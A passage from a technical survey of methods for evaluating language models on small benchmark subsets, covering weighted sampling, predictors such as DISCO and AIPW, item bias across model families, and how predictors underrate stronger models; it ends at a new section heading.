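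It did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. A mislabelled example can look easy, so it is unlikely to be selected but gets a large weight when it is. In the 1,000-item example, failing one of the 20 items drawn from the easy group would lower a model's score by 3 points.

Large weights are also a problem when the surrogate predicts the target poorly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* adapted the weighting used by Berrada and colleagues to models that write out their answers, and found it no better than random sampling. The paper attributes this to the separate weight on each item. Its own stratified method, described earlier, gives every item in a stratum the same weight. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15–28% fewer items than random sampling for the same accuracy, and its estimate stays unbiased even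 if the surrogate sorts the items badly.

### Choosing the next item as results come in

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine a predictor, disagreement and known chances. Their method learns from past results which items tend to go together, then evaluates a new model one item at a time:

1. Predict the new model's chance, p, of solving each item in the benchmark.
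2. Give every item a chance, q, of being drawn next, with higher chances for the more informative items and a small minimum for all of them.
3. Draw an item, run the model on it and record the result, z, as 1 or 0.
4. Update the predictions and repeat.

Each draw from a benchmark of N items gives an estimate of the full score:

average of all the predictions + (z − p)/(N × q)

The final score is the average of these estimates. The second term corrects for the predictor's errors. If the model does better than predicted, the corrections are positive on average and raise the score. Wu and colleagues prove that the score is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

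They also work out the best chances for an idealised case in which the evaluator knows every p. The chance of drawing an item should then be proportional to

√(p(1 − p))

This partly supports choosing items on which models disagree, because the formula favours items whose outcome is uncertain, though only moderately. An item that the model has a 50% chance of solving should be drawn five times as often as one it has a 99% chance of solving, whereas a method that keeps only the top items would never draw the easier one. The uncertainty that matters is also about the model being tested, and a much stronger model may be almost certain to solve an item on which the source models disagree.

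Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using about 2,200 older models for past results and 2,200 newer ones as targets. With 1,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 items, it was as precise as uniform sampling with 7,515. Across both sets of benchmarks they tried, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many items for the same precision. The method's 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time and did not systematically fail for newer or stronger models.

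The factor of five probably overstates the gain over ordinary practice. In Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling, the number of items drawn varies by chance, but the estimate divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of items. This adds noise that an evaluator can avoid by taking a plain average over a fixed number of items. For a model with 40% accuracy, the noise makes the variance about 1.7 times as large, so the gain over a plain average would be closer to a factor of three. The gain that Wu and colleagues report over the best alternative method, a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, is a safer guide.

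The gain also depends on having past results. It was modest when only 0.1% of them were available, and at most a factor of 1.32 on a benchmark with none, where the method used past results from MMLU-Pro instead. The smallest subsets in the main tests had more than 200 items, so those tests don't show how the method would do with the 100 that DISCO uses.

A further drawback for ranking is that the method chooses different items for each model. Lucky or unlucky draws then don't affect all models alike, so they no longer cancel out when models are compared. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models could instead draw one weighted sample, as in the worked example, and use it for all of them.

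### Where the fairness criterion is right and where it goes too far

EffiEval is right that plain averages on items chosen for disagreement are unreliable. They can rank models less accurately than averages on random items, as happened on SafetyBench, and they can rank a new model below an old one that it beats on the full benchmark. DISCO's predictor greatly reduces the error, but it relies on new models following the same pattern as the source models.

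The criterion should not rule out all use of model results. If every item has a known chance of selection and the evaluator weights the score to account for it, the evaluator can use those results to choose items without biasing any model's score. Source models that are a poor guide to the target then make the score less precise, and the evaluator can measure and report that loss. A stricter and more useful rule would therefore apply to the selection chances and the weights, and would let the evaluator use past results.

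But weighting doesn't make the scores equally precise. In the worked example, the new model's standard error is almost three times the old model's, because most of its unexpected results are in a group from which the evaluator drew only 20 items. An evaluator who expects new models to differ from the source models can draw more of the items that no source model has solved. With 10 easy items, 45 split ones and 45 unsolved ones, the standard errors would be 1.9 and 1.1 points.

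## Items that favour some model families

An item can favour some models over others even if nobody used model results to choose it. Educational testers call this differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups have equal overall ability but one is more likely to answer the item correctly. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be easier for students who follow cricket than for students who are equally good at maths but don't. The groups must have equal ability because a stronger group will do better on almost every item, even when there is nothing wrong with the items.

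For language models, the groups are usually families such as Llama or Qwen, whose members descend from the same developer's base models.

DIF makes the mix of items in a subset matter. Suppose a model from family X and a model from family Y each score 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 items. They do equally well on 800 items. On another 100, X's model scores 80% and Y's scores 60%, and on the last 100 the scores are reversed. A 100-item subset with 15 items that favour X and 5 that favour Y will put X's model ahead by 2 points on average, although the two tie on the full benchmark. A random subset has ten of each kind on average, and chance differences in the mix typically move the gap by a little under a point. But a published subset has the same mix every time someone uses it.

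Performance-independent selection, which EffiEval recommends, can't prevent this, because it doesn't use the model results that would show which items favour which family. Subject quotas help only if those items are concentrated in particular subjects.

### Why DIF is not proof of unfairness

A model family trained on a lot of code may do unusually well on items that involve following a procedure. This is a real strength, and dropping those items would hide it. The advantage is unfair only if it comes from something the benchmark isn't meant to measure, such as having seen the question in training. DIF statistics alone can't distinguish a real strength from an unfair advantage.

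The amount of DIF also depends on how researchers define equal ability. If they match models on total score, every speciality of a model family looks like DIF. Li describes a study that matched descendants of Llama and Qwen in this way and found large DIF on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks. Sorting held-out questions by two features that predicted which family they would favour turned a near-tie between the families on two benchmarks into a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction. These figures show how much the mix of questions can matter in an extreme case, but some of the DIF may reflect different strengths.

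### Ranking models on the items with the least DIF

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used a stricter adjustment for ability and measured the effect on rankings. They took the results of thousands of models on five benchmarks and sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their procedure has six steps:

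1. Divide the models' owners (the people or companies that uploaded them) into two halves, so that no owner's models are in both.
2. In one half, describe each model's ability by several numbers instead of one, without using family labels. The benchmarks needed between 8 and 128 numbers.
3. Estimate how much easier or harder each item is for each family than the models' abilities predict.
4. Group the items by subject and difficulty, and keep the half of each group with the smallest family effects. Repeat from step 2 until there have been three rounds, measuring ability only on the kept items so that items with large family effects don't distort it.
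5. Weight the kept items so that each group counts for as much as it does in the full benchmark.
6. Score the other half of the owners' models on these items, then swap the halves and start again.

In step 3, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(u + v + d)))

where u is the contribution of the model's abilities, v is the item's easiness and d is the family effect. The five family effects for an item sum to zero. Suppose d is 0.6 for Llama, −0.3 for Qwen and −0.1 for each of the other three families. If the models would otherwise have an even chance, a Llama model has a 65% chance of solving the item and a Qwen model has a 43% chance. The item's overall DIF is the difference between the largest and smallest effects, which is 0.9 here.

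Dropping any half of a benchmark will change the order of some models. Zheng and Yang therefore also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each group and the same weights. They focused on near-ties, which they defined as pairs of models from different families and owners that score within one point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kendall's tau with full ranking | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
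|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. But on four of the five benchmarks, near-tied pairs reversed 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more often on the low-DIF items than on random items. On MMLU-Pro, the order of two near-tied models on the full benchmark predicted their order on the low-DIF items little better than chance. This result comes from only 308 pairs, and it is not independent of the MMLU result because the two benchmarks share many questions.

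Model pairs with larger score gaps reverse order less often, but some still do. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on random items. On MMLU, the figures were 15.3% and 3.1%.

WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, showed no excess. But it has only 1,267 items, and random halves of it reverse about a third of near-ties, so noise may hide a modest family effect. Its items still favoured the same families fairly consistently in both halves of the owners, so persistent DIF doesn't always change rankings measurably.

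Running more items doesn't solve the problem, because even the low-DIF half of MMLU has about 7,000 items. DIF matters mainly in large subsets, since in a 100-item subset sampling error alone prevents an evaluator from separating models with nearly equal scores.

### How much of the effect is due to families?

Some of these reversals have nothing to do with families. Zheng and Yang repeated the comparison for near-tied models from the same family but different owners. A family effect raises or lowers both models' chances on an item alike, so it shouldn't change their order. They also repeated the main comparison with a second method of estimating ability. The table gives the excess of reversals over random subsets, in percentage points:

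| Benchmark | Different families | Same family | Different families, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 16.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | −0.8 | 2.7 |

On the first four benchmarks, about 10 points of the excess also appear within families, so keeping only low-DIF items must change what the subset measures in some other way too. Zheng and Yang attribute the remaining 6.7 to 18.0 points to differences between families. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, these differences account for less than half of the excess.

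The second method makes the family component less certain. On BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, its total excess is smaller than the same-family excess under the first method. Zheng and Yang did not repeat the same-family comparison with the second method, so it's unclear how much of the effect on those two benchmarks is due to families. The evidence is strongest for MMLU-Pro, where the excess stays large under both methods.

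When Zheng and Yang also matched the random subsets on how well items tell models apart, the four benchmarks still had an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points. The excess is therefore unlikely to be due only to low-DIF items being worse at telling models apart.

Zheng and Yang could not rule out real differences in skill. They tried to pair each kept item with a rejected one from the same group that was about as easy and drew on nearly the same abilities. With a strict limit on how far the two could differ, they found 28 pairs on MMLU-Pro and only one on MMLU. This suggests that the kept and rejected items mostly test different things, in which case some of the reversals may reflect real strengths and weaknesses. They therefore warn that the low-DIF items are not a better benchmark and that DIF doesn't justify removing an item.

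An evaluator also cannot correct for DIF by adjusting one family's scores by a fixed amount, because no family benefits on every benchmark. Using only the low-DIF items instead of all items raised the Gemma models' average score by 2.0 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.5 points on HellaSwag.

Reading the questions may not reveal which items favour a model family either. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls for ten features, such as mathematical reasoning, wordplay and negation. No feature was reliably more common in either group. The check could have missed subtler patterns, and nobody compared the labels with human judgements. Still, the result suggests that quotas for broad types of content won't balance the items that favour each family.

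It is also unclear how long these effects last. Family effects estimated separately from the two halves of the owners had median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, so they are not just noise. But different owners often upload descendants of the same base model, and Li notes that splitting by owner may leave some influence from these relatives, as with models related to a filter's panel. The agreement between the halves is therefore only weak evidence that the effects will carry over to a family's next generation.

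### Differences that family labels miss

Two models from the same family can also have different strengths. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare two descendants of Llama-3-70B on BIG-Bench Hard. OpenBuddy got 3,743 of the 5,761 items right and Smaug got 3,736. OpenBuddy did better on a task about the order of adjectives, while Smaug did better on logical deduction with three objects. A slight change in a subset's mix of these tasks could therefore change which model ranks higher. Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

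Their method, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), looks for these patterns without dividing models into groups. It places every model and item on a two-dimensional map and estimates the chance of a right answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ + β − distance)))

where θ is the model's overall performance and β is the item's easiness. If θ + β = 2, a model at a distance of 1 from the item has a 73% chance of solving it, and an equally able model at a distance of 2 has a 50% chance.

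Luo and colleagues mapped 1,348 models and found that items from the same task often formed clusters according to their correct answer. In a true-or-false puzzle task called Web of Lies, BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, as would happen if each model always gave the same answer. On a subset of ten items, seven with the answer "Yes", BgGPT would score 70% and Hebrew-Gemma 30%, although neither had shown any ability to solve the puzzles.

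The scoring method can strengthen such patterns. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that items with the same correct answer clustered more when they scored the option letter than when they scored the option's full text. The prompt was the same in both cases, so some of the apparent favouritism comes from the scoring rule rather than the question.

Removing the answer effect can move a model hundreds of places in the ranking. A version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model built on Llama-70B got nearly the same number of items right (3,253 and 3,239). When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. In the separate test, a similar adjustment to the option-letter scores made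 the ranking agree less with the one based on full option text, with Spearman's coefficient across 17 of the models falling from 0.98 to 0.88.

The unadjusted results for this pair already show the risk of using a small subset. Of the items that only one of the two models solved, the Phi model solved 1,086 and the DeepSeek model solved 1,072. On 100 random items, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 6 points, while the true gap is 0.2 points.

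### Few items defeat only one family

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *EIP* that seems to contradict the finding that family effects matter. Their method estimates a question's difficulty from the models that fail it. Each failing model adds weight to the question's estimated difficulty, and strong models that rarely fail add the most. To check whether one family's weaknesses could distort these estimates, they looked for family-dominated questions, where a single family supplies more than 90% of the weight and at least two of its members fail.

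Of 35,550 questions given to 30 models, only 246 (0.69%) met this definition. Qwen dominated 232 of them, Llama 13 and Phi one. Qwen's share is large partly because about a third of the models were Qwen models, while a family with one model could never qualify. None of the 246 was among the 1,000 hardest questions, which is unsurprising because models from many families fail those.

This result is compatible with Zheng and Yang's because the 90% threshold detects only questions that almost no other family fails. In the earlier example, a Llama model had a 65% chance of solving an item and a Qwen model had 43%. If ten models from each family try it, about 3.5 Llama models and 5.7 Qwen models will fail. With equal weights, Qwen models account for 62% of the failures, far below the threshold, even though the item clearly favours Llama.

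Such items can still decide which of two nearly tied models scores higher. If 5% of a benchmark's items favour Llama by this much and the rest favour neither family, a Llama model scores 1.1 points higher than an equally able Qwen model. By contrast, the 232 questions that Qwen dominates make up 0.65% of the total, so they can change the gap between two models by at most 0.65 points.

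## Whether a subset works for models not used to choose it

Evaluators build a subset from old models' results but want to use it on new models. Whether the subset seems to work in tests depends heavily on how researchers divide the models into sources, which are used to choose the subset, and targets, which are used to test it. In an interpolation test, the targets resemble the sources, usually because the researchers split one pool at random. In an extrapolation test, the targets are stronger than all the sources, as when a developer's new model outperforms all earlier ones.

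### Why predictors underrate stronger models

Part of a predictor's advantage over a plain average comes from discounting luck. Suppose the source models' full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the standard error on 50 random items is 7 points. If a model scores 60% on the subset, some of its 10-point lead over the average is probably luck. The best linear correction keeps only this fraction of the lead:

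8²/(8² + 7²) = 0.57

The estimate is then 50 + 0.57 × 10 = 55.7%. For models from the same pool, this correction lowers the average error from 5.6 points to 4.2.

Suppose a new model's true score is 80%. It will get about 80% on the subset, and the formula turns this into 50 + 0.57 × 30 = 67%, which is 13 points too low. The plain average would be off by only about 4.5 points. The formula removes those 13 points of real improvement as if they were luck, because no source model scored that high.

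Running more items reduces the first problem. With 200 items, the formula would keep 84% of the lead, and the estimate would be only 5 points too low. More items do not help with a second problem, which is caused by items that every source model fails. When a regression is used, solving these items does not raise a new model's estimated score, as in the earlier example with 1,000 items.

### Eleven methods on similar and stronger models

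In their study of 19 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 11 methods, using results from more than 80 models on each benchmark. For interpolation, they drew 75% of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. For extrapolation, they used the weakest 50% as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for seven of the methods. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The last row is a method from statistics that Zhang and colleagues brought to this problem.

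| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Items and weights chosen together (Lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
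| GP-IRT, the blended estimator from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Ridge regression had a large advantage when the target models were similar to the source models, but lost it when the targets were stronger. On random items, its error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain average. Searching through 10,000 subsets hardly helped, because the search used the same weak source models to evaluate each subset.

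Quadrupling the number of items didn't help much either. If discounting luck were the only problem, the error should have fallen much further than 11.1 points. The regressions probably also learned patterns that don't hold for stronger models, such as giving no weight to items that no source model solved.

Anchor Points and GP-IRT performed much better, though neither beat the plain average. They probably did better because both partly average the target's own answers. GP-IRT also uses predictions from item response theory, which can estimate a new model's ability as higher than that of every source model.

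The gap in strength between sources and targets makes this a hard test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder test on ImageNet, using only classifiers below 80% accuracy as sources. Ridge regression still beat the plain average for targets similar to the sources, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80% accuracy.

### Correcting the predictor with the target's own answers

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) also uses a predictor, but checks it against the target's answers:

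1. Draw n of the benchmark's N items at random and run the target on them.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on it. The n items are the training data, so each target gets its own regression.
3. Predict the target's result on every item in the benchmark and average the predictions.
4. Add the average amount by which the target's real results on the n items exceed the predictions for those items.

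The average in step 3 covers both the n items and the rest, so one can rearrange the sum as

estimate = A + (1 − n/N) × (P_rest − P_run)

Here A is the target's average on the n items, P_run is the average prediction for those items, and P_rest is the average prediction for the rest. The formula adjusts A for a sample that happens to be too easy or too hard. Suppose a target solves 80% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. If the predictions average 80% on those items but 74% on the rest, the sample was probably easy, and the estimate is 80 − 0.95 × 6 = 74.3%.

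A poor predictor does limited damage. If all its predictions are 10 points too low, P_rest and P_run both fall by 10 and the estimate stays the same. If the predictions have nothing to do with the target's results, P_rest and P_run still differ only by chance, because the evaluator drew the items at random. That difference shrinks as the sample grows. The estimate is therefore consistent, which means that it approaches the true score in large samples however bad the predictor is. It can still have a small bias with 50 items, because AIPW fits the regression to the same answers that it uses for the correction. (The name refers to inverse-probability weighting, but all the weights are equal here because every item has the same chance of selection.)

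With stronger targets, AIPW's error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. This is a small gain. On average, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar targets and by 13% for stronger ones. According to a formula that Zhang and colleagues cite, it can cut the variance by a share of at most

ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. When n is a small part of N, a 30% cut in error requires a correlation of about 0.7, and a 13% cut requires about 0.5. So the source models still help to predict which items a stronger model will solve, but less well. With 200 items, the gain on stronger targets was only 2%. Six of the 19 benchmarks have fewer than 600 items, so 200 items are a large part of them and the formula allows less improvement.

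*BayesAME* (2026) adds a Bayesian version of AIPW, which matched or beat the original on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on the business and law questions of MMLU-Pro.

In Zhang and colleagues' averages, random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method when the targets are stronger than the sources, but not when they are similar, although the paper concludes that it wins in both cases. With similar targets, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points on 100 items, while the best method had 2.7 on 50. With 200 items for the plain average and 100 for the best method, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.1 and 2.0 points. With stronger targets, the plain average had an error of 3.1 points on 100 items, while AIPW, the best method, had 4.0 on 50. An evaluator who expects a new model to be much stronger than the old ones should therefore spend money on more items before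 spending it on source models.

### Larger errors for unusual models

A target can also differ from the sources without being stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured how far two models agree in their right and wrong answers beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

If two models each have 80% accuracy and their results are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84% of items, their similarity is 0.5.

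For almost every method except the plain average of random items, the error was larger for target models that were less similar to the source models. Zhang and colleagues first adjusted the errors because very high and very low scores are easier to estimate. For ridge regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation in error.

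AIPW had the same weakness, because its predictions are less useful for an unusual model. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than the plain average with 100, but the plain average did better for the targets least like the sources.

This is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose two models both score 75% on the full benchmark. One is a fine-tuned version of a popular model with dozens of relatives among the source models, and the other comes from a new developer with an unusual training method. If a predictor puts the first at 74% and the second at 68%, it penalises the second for being unfamiliar. EffiEval's rule against choosing items by model results wouldn't prevent this, because the bias comes from the predictor and can occur even when the items are chosen at random. The average error can also be low despite this bias if most of the test models have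 relatives among the source models.

### Newer models and stronger models

Rubinstein and colleagues consider a split by strength an artificial stress test, so their main tests of DISCO used newer models as targets, with 13 January 2024 as the dividing date. On MMLU, DISCO ranked models about as well with the split by date as with a random one.

A split by date is a milder test because newer models are not always better. Developers keep releasing small models and fine-tuned versions of old ones, so the scores of old and new models overlap. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried two splits by strength. The last two columns give Spearman's coefficient on MMLU with 100 items:

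| Split | Sources | Targets | DISCO | Random items, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 10% | 0.986 | 0.921 |
| By date | Oldest 90% | Newest 10% | 0.987 | 0.916 |
| By strength, without a gap | Weakest 90% | Strongest 10% | 0.981 | 0.898 |
| By strength, with a gap | Weakest 50% | Strongest 30% | 0.892 | 0.874 |

DISCO did well when the targets were only slightly stronger than the best sources. In the last row, 8.2 points separate the weakest target from the strongest source, and DISCO's lead over random items shrinks to 0.018. This lead is less than a third of the standard deviation of the random-item result, so it may be due to chance.

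The predicted scores must be much further off in that test, although Rubinstein and colleagues give only rank correlations for it. DISCO's usual predictor, a random forest, averages the known scores of source models, so it cannot predict a score higher than the best source model's. Its prediction for every target must therefore be at least 8.2 points too low.

Rubinstein and colleagues concede that DISCO's main limitation is that it is vulnerable to changes in the population of models. New architectures, training methods or objectives can produce patterns of answers that the source models never showed. They suggest retraining the predictor periodically on newer models or adapting the choice of items. They also argue that a large gap between new models and the source models doesn't occur in practice, because early versions of a new model are often worse than the best existing ones, and an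 occasional full evaluation can keep the gap small.

That argument is good for a developer who tests many versions of a fairly ordinary model, but weaker for a hard benchmark on which all existing models do badly, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. A model that scored 30% would have been far outside the range of scores used to train any predictor at the time.

Retraining also requires many models. With 100 items from MMLU, DISCO's coefficient depended on the number of source models as follows:

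| Source models | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.652 | 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.987 |

The plain average of random items reached 0.916, so DISCO did worse than random sampling when it used 30 source models and better when it used 100. Rubinstein and colleagues estimate that running a model with 32 billion parameters on all of MMLU takes 8.5 hours on one H100 GPU. Running 100 replacement source models of that size would take about 850 hours, unless their results are already public.

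### Does a better predictor help?

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved both the choice of items and the predictor. Their method, mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), adds one item at a time. At each step it picks the item with the highest value of

information about the full score/average information shared with the items already chosen

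This avoids the redundancy that can arise in DISCO when several disputed items split the models in the same way. The predictor is kernel ridge regression, which accounts for pairs of items as well as single items, so solving both items in a pair can raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the strength split on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 source models and 10% of the items:

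| Method | Error, similar targets | Error, stronger targets | Kendall's tau, similar targets | Kendall's tau, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Random items, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The new method was the best of the four for similar targets and the worst for stronger ones. The share of model pairs it put in the wrong order rose from 8% to 24%, while with random items the share stayed at about 12%. Underrating every strong model by the same amount, such as 10 points, would not have changed their order, so the method's errors must have differed between models.

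Closing the gap between sources and targets only partly solved the problem. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the 30 sources from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest 50%, the error was still 7.6 points. DISCO ranked models far better without a gap, but it had 385 sources and used answer probabilities, so the results are hard to compare.

Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the sources. mRMR tends to choose items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may solve all of them. A practical reason to prefer random items is that if a new model is stronger than every source, the evaluator can still drop the predictor and report the plain average, or use AIPW. A subset of mostly medium-difficulty items doesn't allow this, because its plain average doesn't estimate the full-benchmark score.

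These results use the same leaderboard data as Zhang and colleagues' study, so the two are not fully independent. The results still show that a more accurate predictor can have the same weakness as a simple one.

### Models from a new family

Predictions seem to suffer less when the target model comes from a new family than when it is stronger than the source models. Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time, including Qwen and Llama, and drew the source models from the rest. For mRMR, the error stayed at 1.5 points and Kendall's tau fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. The error rose from 1.8 to 2.1 points for GP-IRT and from 3.4 to 4.2 for Anchor Points. So a predictor can work for a family absent from its source models if other families have models of about the same strength.

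In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed TailoredBench, found larger effects with only 30 items. They estimated the scores of Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using two equally sized sets of source models, only one of which included Llama models.

| Method | Error with Llama sources | Error without | Kendall's tau with Llama sources | Kendall's tau without |
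|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| GP-IRT | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| TailoredBench | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Yuan and colleagues say that every method did worse without Llama sources. Every method did rank models less accurately, but the score error of Anchor Points fell slightly. The test covers one family and one benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than the test by Bowyer and colleagues, which held out five families. Bowyer and colleagues also used larger subsets, of about 50 to 1,200 items, which may explain why they found smaller effects.

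In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) left out the target model's whole family in all their main comparisons. Their method compares the text of models' responses instead of just marking them right or wrong. It converts each response into a list of numbers, places models with similar responses close together on a map, and predicts a new model's score from its position.

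With 16 items from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the new method had an error of 5.1 points, compared with 9.6 for the plain average. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the plain average did worse than guessing the average score of the other models, which gave an error of 9.3 points without running any items. With 64 maths problems, the plain average did better than the new method, with an error of 3.9 points compared with 7.0.

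Helm and colleagues prove that their approach beats the plain average when there are enough source models. The proof assumes that every target model is close to some source model, which they note may require a large and diverse collection. A model much stronger than all earlier ones breaks this assumption, no matter how many earlier models the collection includes.

### Tailoring the subset to each model

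If similarity is what makes a predictor work, an evaluator can look for the source models that are most similar to each target. TailoredBench does this in four steps:

1. Cluster the items by the results of all source models and choose ten items as a probe.
2. Run the target on the probe and keep the source models whose results match it best. On the five benchmarks tested, this left between 33 and 45 models.
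3. Cluster the items again using only those models. The ten probe items stay, and the new clusters supply 10 to 30 more.
4. Estimate the target's result on every other item from its result on the item at the centre of the same cluster.

The last step adjusts for differences in difficulty within a cluster. If c is the target's result on the central item, and s_centre and s_item are the shares of the chosen source models that solve the central item and the other item, the estimate is

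(c + 0.5) × (s_item + 0.5)/(s_centre + 0.5) − 0.5

Suppose 80% of the source models solve the central item and 60% solve the other item. The formula then estimates a target's probability of solving the other item as 0.77 if the target solves the central item and −0.08 if it fails. A probability can't be negative, so the formula is only a rough adjustment.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with about 100 to 150 models each, using 20 to 40 items. On average, its error was 31.4% lower than the best of three alternatives: random sampling, Anchor Points and GP-IRT. With 30 items from HellaSwag, the error was 1.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the best alternative. The gain was much smaller on POPE, which checks whether models describe objects that are not in a picture, with errors of 3.1 and 3.4 points.

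The advantage also shrinks as the subset grows. With 150 HellaSwag items, TailoredBench and GP-IRT both had an error of 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues did not compare TailoredBench with ridge regression on random items, which did better than GP-IRT in Zhang and colleagues' interpolation test.

Matching on the ten probe items found source models from the target's own family to some extent. On average, Llama targets were matched with 6.4 Llama models and 5.5 Mistral models, and Mistral targets with 7.6 Mistral models and 3.0 Llama models. But Yuan and colleagues split their models at random, so apart from the Llama test, their results concern interpolation. If a target is stronger than every source model, the method can find the most similar source models, but all of them will be weaker than the target.

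### Adaptive testing and ageing items

Adaptive testing chooses items one at a time. Rubinstein and colleagues cite Fluid Benchmarking, a 2025 method by Hofmann and colleagues that uses item response theory to choose items for each model based on its earlier answers. A model that keeps answering correctly gets harder items, as in many computer-based exams for people.

This avoids wasting easy items on a strong model. In the earlier Fisher information example, one well-matched item provides as much information as about 14 that are much too easy. An evaluator can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Bowyer and colleagues list this as an attraction of adaptive methods, but point out that a fixed subset is simpler and lets the evaluator run many items at once.

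Adaptive testing still depends on the source models for its item difficulties. If every source model failed the same 50 items, their results show that these items are hard, but not which are slightly too hard for those models and which are much harder. The test then can't order those items properly for a model that is better than all the sources. It will at least present some of them, whereas a fixed subset of medium-difficulty items may contain none.

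Item difficulties can also go out of date. If a question and its answer appear in training data, newer models may easily solve an item that older ones could not. Suppose an item with discrimination 2 had a difficulty of 1 for the source models, but now behaves as if its difficulty were −1. A new model of ability 0 has an 88% chance of solving it, while the old parameters imply 12%. Each such success makes the model look more able than it is. Shrinkage in a regression causes the opposite error, so a new model can be overrated or underrated depending on the method. An evaluator can check for outdated difficulties by running some recent models on the full benchmark and comparing their results with the old parameters' predictions.

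The experiments are also becoming dated. About nine in ten of the language models in DISCO were released before mid-January 2024, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues relied largely on public leaderboards of open models. None of these studies reports separate results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A reasoning model may fail an item because it reaches its output limit, which has little to do with why older models failed, so its errors may be harder to predict from those of older models.

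## Choosing items without any model's scores

A selection method that doesn't use data on whether models answered correctly needs no source models, so it works on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. It also avoids the assumption that new models resemble old ones, which led to large errors on stronger models. But it still needs some way to tell items apart, and researchers have tried examining one model's internal state as it answers, rating what each item demands, and comparing the items' text.

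### Counting neurons

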